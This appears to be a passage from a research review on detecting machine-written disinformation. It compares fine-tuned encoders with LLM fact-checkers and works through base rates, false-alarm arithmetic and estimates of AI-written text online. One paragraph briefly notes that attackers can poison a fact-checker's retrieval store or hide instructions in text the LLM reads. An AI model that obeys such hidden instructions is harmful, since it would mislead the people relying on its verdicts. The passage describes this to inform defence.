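Changing only the tone of articles barely lowered the encoders' scores in *MANTIS*. RoBERTa scored 89.9 on both the original PolitiFact articles and the versions with a changed tone, whereas Tahmasebi and colleagues measured a large drop. The *MANTIS* prompts were stricter about preserving facts, and two annotators agreed that 58 of 60 rewrites kept the factual claims. Some of the drop that Tahmasebi and colleagues measured may therefore have come from altered facts in their rewrites.

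All of these articles came from sources the encoders had trained on. Fine-tuning can lower a detector's score when the test material differs from the training data, as it did in a test on Chinese social media posts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an LLM, as a detector on English celebrity news and applied it to 1,350 posts from the platform Weibo. On the original posts, it scored 61.1, while the same LLM scored 66.3 without fine-tuning and Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.9. Once the posts had been rewritten, however, the fine-tuned detector held up far better than plain Llama. The paper reports no encoder scores on this test.

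Arif and colleagues compared classifiers on COVID-19 tweets, and GPT-2 was the most accurate, at 96.3% against 95.3% for BERT-base. This doesn't show that LLMs outperform fine-tuned encoders, because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and was fine-tuned on the same labelled tweets. The difference is also about 13 of some 1,284 test tweets. BERT-base, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet have identical accuracy, precision, recall and F1 to four decimal places. Arif and colleagues suggest that a small, balanced dataset led the models to similar solutions, but a reporting error seems more likely because the four models were pretrained so differently.

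### What changes when a model can look things up

Given the council's minutes, a model can check the invented Eastmere story by comparing the two texts and deciding whether the minutes support the story's claim, refute it, or are insufficient. New facts can be covered by adding documents, without retraining the model.

*ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, classified 52.0% of real-world claims correctly from memory on AVeriTeC, a benchmark for fact-checking systems. A system built on the same LLM with live web search classified 76.4% correctly.

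Fact-checking scores can overstate how well an LLM would judge a new falsehood, because somebody may already have published the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 LLMs on about 6,100 claims from PolitiFact, using its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 in macro-F1 from memory, and models with built-in reasoning did only slightly better. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the article about the claim in question was among the top three results 96% of the time, so the model mostly had to find the matching entry and copy the verdict.

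This is still useful, since old falsehoods often recirculate. But it does not show that an LLM can check a story nobody has examined, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news. Their web-search results have the same weakness. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article. Search did not help Google's Gemini models, which almost never cited a source.

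*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison of several kinds of system on four datasets. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. Random guessing scored between 22 and 33. Sanctuary was the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition.

| System | AVeriTeC (web claims) | SciFact (biomedical claims) | ClimateCheck (social media) | Climate-FEVER (climate claims) |
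|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier, claim only | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned, claim only | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with retrieved evidence | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| Sanctuary, with retrieved evidence | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |

The fine-tuned encoder did about as well as a classifier that only counts words, which suggests that both relied on patterns in how people phrase true and false claims. Those patterns were strongest in ClimateCheck, where the encoder beat every system that was given evidence. The claims in ClimateCheck are informal posts that share few words with the evidence, 394,000 scientific abstracts, so searches often returned irrelevant studies. Llama did worse with these studies than without them.

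When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with passages chosen by human annotators, Llama's accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. They repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It classified 81% correctly with no evidence supplied, 38% with passages retrieved by matching words, and 87% with the annotators' evidence. The annotators' evidence added only four correct answers, which could be chance, but the drop with retrieved passages is too large for that. Some of the 81% probably comes from published fact-checks in the model's training data, since AVeriTeC dates from 2023 and Opus 4.8 is much newer.

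Better retrieval would not remove every error. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced evidence through a fact-checking system in which one LLM with 9 billion parameters checked 293 claims. It checked them first against small stores of annotated evidence and then against full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections, and letting the LLM plan extra searches did not recover the loss.

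With the small stores, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. The LLM had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15 of these, and the system's validation rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. One claim said that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The LLM reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no passage to back that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

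Encoders, like LLMs, can compare a claim with evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues use one encoder to find passages and another to rank them, and researchers have long fine-tuned BERT to decide whether a passage supports a claim. But Usmanova and colleagues gave their fine-tuned encoders only the claim, and the *MANTIS* encoders received only the article. None of these studies compares a fine-tuned encoder with an LLM given the same passages, so they don't show whether LLMs judge evidence better.

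### How well human readers do

Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. Participants rated each text on one scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and on another from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Ratings on the first scale did not differ significantly between human and machine writing (p = 0.38). The average rating on that scale was close to the midpoint for all six LLMs, including models with only 7 billion parameters.

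The 2,318 judgments are weaker evidence for the null result than their number suggests, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human-written news, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. Readers evidently had no strong ability to tell the two apart, but they may have had a modest one. Dawkins and colleagues similarly found that people performed near chance when reading a fine-tuned LLM's tweets.

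People who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately (r = 0.35, or about 12% of the variation in accuracy between people). This may not show skill, because when nearly every text is machine-written, someone who always guesses "machine" will score high.

Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". This apparent fatigue matters to anyone who employs moderators, but the published counts are inconsistent. They report that each participant judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the reported total. That total averages 2.2 judgments per person, so few people can have reached 30 texts, and the evidence for fatigue must come from a small group.

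Fine-tuned encoders are clearly better than people at detecting machine-written text when they have been trained on output from the model that wrote it. Judging whether a text is true is different, because people can look things up, as the more successful volunteer did in Schuster and colleagues' test.

### Cost, labels and reasons

| | Labelled data | Work for each text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
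| Fine-tuned encoder | Hundreds to thousands of texts, ideally from where it will run | One pass through about 0.3 billion weights | A probability |
| LLM from memory | None to start, some to choose a prompt | A pass through billions of weights for each word of the answer | A verdict and, on request, an explanation |
| LLM with search | None to start, but it needs reliable documents | Searches and often several LLM calls | A verdict with passages to check |

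BERT-large's weights take up about 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while the Llama-based detector in *MANTIS* needs about 16 gigabytes. Extra LLM steps can greatly increase computing time. AdSent, which has an LLM neutralise the tone of every text before classifying it, used 14 GPU-hours on the Weibo test. The *MANTIS* detector, which classifies the text directly, used 0.17.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports that searching adds hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim. At one second per text, a platform would need about 12 parallel copies of the system to check a million posts a day. A large company could afford this, but an article can contain dozens of claims, and Pavlíček and colleagues' more elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many LLM calls as a single search.

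Encoders need few labels when the test data resembles the training data, as their PolitiFact scores after training on 360 articles show. Labels for new stories are harder to get, and once a fact-checker has published a verdict, an LLM with search could look it up.

An LLM's explanation is an advantage only if it is sound. The Labor Day case shows that the written reasoning can contradict the verdict, and DeVerna and colleagues cite experimental evidence that inaccurate or badly justified fact-checks make people worse at judging headlines. A retrieved passage is more useful than an explanation from memory, because a moderator can read it and disagree.

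Search also gives attackers a new target. Wei and colleagues describe how attackers can plant false documents where a fact-checking system will retrieve them, or hide instructions in the text that the LLM processes. An encoder that receives only the article has no evidence store to poison, though attackers can still fool it by rewriting the article.

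## How far can an alarm be trusted when machine-written disinformation is rare?

How often an alarm is right depends on the detector and on how common its target is. If a detector catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, 95% of its alarms are right on a balanced test set. If only about 2% of the texts are machine-written, 29% of its alarms are right. Alarms about authorship are getting more reliable, because some commercial detectors now make far fewer false alarms and machine writing has become common on the open web. But they are not becoming better evidence of disinformation, because much ordinary writing now involves an LLM.

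### From a test score to an alarm

Precision, the share of flagged texts that really belong to the class, follows from three numbers:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Researchers set the base rate of machine-written texts in a balanced test set at 50%, but the base rate on a platform may be very different. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) estimated that LLMs had generated 2.15% of the 2024 texts in a collection of fact-checked social media posts. At that rate, 100,000 texts would include 2,150 written by machines and 97,850 written by people. A provenance detector with a 95% detection rate (recall) and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 2,040 of the machine texts and 4,890 of the human ones, so only 29% of its roughly 6,900 alarms would be correct. With the same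 detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, it would raise about 3,000 alarms, and 68% would be correct.

The table gives the precision for other combinations, assuming a 95% detection rate. The 24% row matches a recent estimate for web pages, discussed below.

| Machine-written share | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 2.15% | 29% | 68% | 95% |
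| 24% | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

An alarm multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. At a base rate of 2.15%, the odds start at about 1 to 46, so an alarm must multiply them by more than 46 to be right more often than wrong. The first detector above multiplies them by 19. Catching every machine-written text would raise that only to 20, while cutting its false positive rate to 1% would raise it to 95. When machine-written texts are rare, a developer gains much more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few of those texts.

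### Where the 2.15% comes from

Macko and colleagues used MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts matched to claims that professional fact-checkers have examined. Their data end in March 2024, so the figure for 2024 covers three months. They fine-tuned two copies of the LLM Gemma-2-9B on different benchmarks to detect machine-written text. They counted a text as machine-written if one detector gave it a probability of 1.0 and the other gave it a probability above 0. In Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, they ignored one detector's high-confidence predictions because it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human-written texts in those languages.

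The rule flagged 0.93% of the texts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from 2024. It is strict, but nobody calibrated it to produce a known false positive rate on MultiClaim's posts.

Macko and colleagues tested the rule on five labelled benchmarks, where at least 93% of the texts it flagged were machine-written. They concluded that LLMs had generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 texts, which is 93% of the 1.85% that the rule flagged. This doesn't follow, because precision falls when machine-written texts are rarer, and between 50% and 89% of the benchmark texts were machine-written. On the benchmark with the lowest precision, the rule caught 69% of machine-written texts and flagged 4.8% of human ones. With the same error rates, precision would be 24% if 2.15% of texts were machine-written.

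The 2021 texts give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate. Few people used LLMs to write posts before ChatGPT, so most of the 0.93% that were flagged were probably false alarms, though some may have been machine translations. If the detectors kept making false alarms at that rate, about half of the texts they flagged in 2023 were written by people.

### Correcting a count for detector error

The share of texts that a detector flags is a mixture of correct and false alarms:

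flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how many scientific papers LLMs wrote. It takes the false positive rate from papers of 2020 to 2022 and assumes that the detector catches every LLM-written paper, so the estimate is too low if the detector misses any.

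The next table applies the full formula to the 2.15% for 2024, using the error rates from each of the five benchmarks in turn.

| Benchmark | False positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI (mixed sources) | 0.25% | 51.9% | 3.7% |
| MultiSocial (social media) | 1.08% | 49.9% | 2.2% |
| MULTITuDE (news) | 0.93% | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| MIX (mixed sources) | 4.76% | 69.2% | below zero |
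| SemEval (essays and news) | 5.79% | 98.5% | below zero |

The last two false positive rates can't apply to MultiClaim, because they give a negative share and because the rule flagged less than 1% of the 2021 texts in total. If the false positive rate is 0.93% and the detection rate is between 50% and 98.5%, the corrected share is between 1.3% and 2.5%. The published 2.15% is therefore reasonable, but partly by luck, because the machine texts that the rule missed roughly offset the human texts it wrongly flagged.

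When the share of machine-written disinformation is small, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. If the detection rate is 50%, an error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate moves the estimate by about one point, which is half of a 2% estimate.

### Machine-written articles on news sites

Hanley and Durumeric (2024), in *Machine-Made Media*, applied a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base detector to 15.46 million English articles published by 3,074 news sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Other researchers and the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check had labelled 1,059 of the sites unreliable and 2,015 mainstream. The detector was trained on articles by people and by 19 language models, including some that other models had paraphrased or partly rewritten.

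The detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of 10,000 human-written articles from 2015 at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Hanley and Durumeric raised the cut-off to 0.98, which cut the false positive rate to 1% but also lowered the detection rate on ChatGPT's rewrites of news articles from 82% to 64%. At a base rate of 2.15%, the change would raise precision from 24% to 58% but double the number of those rewrites that the detector misses.

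Between January 2022 and May 2023, the average share of flagged articles rose from 0.88% to 1.39% on mainstream sites and from 0.39% to 2.22% on unreliable ones. The growth was largest on the least popular sites. Mainstream sites started higher, probably because some already published automated reports. Bloomberg and the Associated Press were using such software by 2019.

The 0.39% figure is below the detector's 1% false positive rate on the 2015 articles, so its false positive rate on the unreliable sites must have been below 1% too. Using each group's January 2022 share as its false positive rate, and 64% as the detection rate, gives corrected shares for May 2023 of 2.9% on unreliable sites and 0.8% on mainstream ones. The mainstream figure counts only the growth since January 2022, because the correction also subtracts the genuine automated reports.

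Hanley and Durumeric describe their figures as conservative because the detector misses some machine text, but false alarms inflate them. The increase is more certain than the level, provided that the error rates stayed the same. A second count that doesn't depend on the detector supports the increase. The number of articles containing ChatGPT phrases such as "as an AI language model" rose from almost none in early 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. Some of these were probably stories that quoted ChatGPT, since Forbes and the Daily Mail published the most.

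The study measures machine-written text on unreliable sites, which is not the same as machine-written disinformation. Flagged articles on those sites covered COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine, but also the love life of the singer Ed Sheeran.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Machine-written text is much more common now. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for detector error with a more detailed version of the calculation above, using separate error rates by language, text length and type of site. They estimated the false positive rates from pages dating from before 2022.

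Correcting for false positives was essential. The researchers had set their main detector, a fine-tuned Llama model, to flag 1% of human-written text on benchmarks. On pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language. Without the correction, more than a quarter of bilingual pages from before ChatGPT existed would have been counted as machine-written. The researchers also tried a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large but dropped it, partly because it caught only 0.5% of non-English machine-written text.

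*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the commercial detector Pangram flagged 9.1% of 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as wholly or partly AI-generated. In published tests, Pangram's false positive rate was between 0.001% and 0.08%, so false alarms can explain almost none of the 9.1%.

Estimates of how much social media text is AI-generated vary widely. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, cite an estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found much less on Reddit between 2022 and 2024, with monthly peaks of 8.5% in a forum for teenagers and 1.3% in one for politics. They counted only comments of at least 250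 tokens that their detector rated at 0.99 or higher. The length limit excluded three quarters of the 38 million comments, so the study provides little evidence about short posts.

None of these studies counted disinformation. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 fact checks of possibly AI-made content that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. Two featured chatbot text, and most of the rest concerned video, audio or images. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,361 fact checks in the EU and Norway in June 2026 concerned AI-made or AI-altered content, and EDMO (2026) gives 17% for February. Those shares cover every format, and the published examples are images and videos.

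The fact checks show that fact-checkers seldom identify false text written by LLMs, but LLMs may still write a lot of it. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and a machine-written rumour usually looks like any other rumour, whereas a fake video often has visible flaws. None of these counts directly updates the 2.15% from early 2024, and the rate today could easily be several times higher.

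### Who bears the false alarms

At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who writes 200 posts has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent, but they probably aren't. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. If errors on a platform cluster by writer in the same way, most users will never get a false alarm and a few will get them repeatedly.

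A single alarm can have serious consequences. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

Detectors can flag some groups' writing more often than others'. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores for authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than for those in the United States and Britain. The scores can't show whether those authors used AI more or whether the detector reacted to local styles of writing, but a platform with one cut-off would probably flag more of their posts either way. In American newspapers, Pangram flagged 31% of non-English articles, most of them in Spanish, and 8% of English ones. Russell and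 colleagues suspect that bilingual local outlets rely more on translation and other automation.

When a detector flags a true text that someone wrote with an LLM, it is right about authorship. The alarm becomes false only when a platform treats it as a sign of disinformation. Suppose that machines wrote 24% of 100,000 texts, as on the web, and that 2% of both the human and the machine texts are false (a made-up figure). The table shows how many texts of each kind (human or machine, true or false) two detectors would flag. The provenance detector catches 95% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. The veracity detector is as accurate as RoBERTa-large was on celebrity news after Su, Cardie and Nakov trained it on equal amounts of all four kinds.

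| Kind of text | Number | Flagged by provenance detector | Flagged by veracity detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human real | 74,480 | 745 | 24,876 |
| Machine real | 23,520 | 22,344 | 3,105 |
| Human fake | 1,520 | 15 | 1,277 |
| Machine fake | 480 | 456 | 477 |
| All | 100,000 | 23,560 | 29,735 |
| Share that is false | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.9% |

The provenance detector is right about authorship in 97% of its alarms, but the texts it flags are no more likely to be false than texts picked at random. More than 22,000 of the texts it flags are machine-written but true. The veracity detector is somewhat better at finding false texts, but it flags almost 25,000 true texts written by people.

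The example assumes that machine and human texts are equally likely to be false, which may not hold. Russell and colleagues report that articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as articles labelled human-written. In election news that Macko and colleagues examined, however, their rule flagged 3.3% of the fake articles and 2.6% of the real ones. Machine authorship may be useful evidence that a text is false in some settings, but its value has to be measured in each.

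With some detectors, translation causes fewer false alarms than one might expect. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages, and translation was far more likely to remove a verdict of AI use than to create one. A fine-tuned encoder may behave differently. For example, a detector trained on MultiSocial's paraphrased posts learns to flag posts that people wrote themselves and then asked an LLM to reword.

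How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on what counts as AI use. GPTZero and Pangram both have a "mixed" category between "AI" and "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a much higher false positive rate for Pangram when "mixed" verdicts count as AI use. A platform that wants to spare people who only used AI to polish their prose should act on the "AI" verdict alone.

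### What an evaluation should report

An operator needs to know the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. Accuracy and macro-F1 on a balanced test set are not substitutes, because they don't show how many errors fall on harmless texts. Operators can use the detection rate and false positive rate to calculate precision for their own base rate. The human texts in the test should come from the place where the detector will run. Hanley and Durumeric's 1% false positive rate, based on 2015 articles, overestimated the rate on unreliable sites, while the 1% that Visokay and colleagues set on benchmarks greatly underestimated the rate on bilingual pages.

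Results for each of the four kinds of text matter just as much. The flag rates in the last table come directly from such a breakdown, and readers can substitute other proportions of human and machine text, or of true and false text.

Every rate also needs a confidence interval. If a cut-off is set on 1,000 human texts to give a false positive rate of 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. At a base rate of 2.15% and a detection rate of 95%, the precision could then be anywhere from 57% to 84%. Narrowing the false positive rate to between 0.8% and 1.2% takes about 10,000 human texts, and very low rates need even larger tests. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a newer version of the commercial detector, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. That is a false positive rate of 0.01%, with a 95% interval from about 0.001% to 0.04%, which is low enough for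 most alarms to be right even if only one text in a thousand is machine-written.

These intervals are calculated as if each text were an independent test. If false alarms cluster by website or by writer, 10,000 texts from 20 sites provide much less information than 10,000 texts from 10,000 sites. Evaluators should then calculate the intervals by resampling whole sites or accounts, and report the false positive rate for the worst-affected ones as well as the average.
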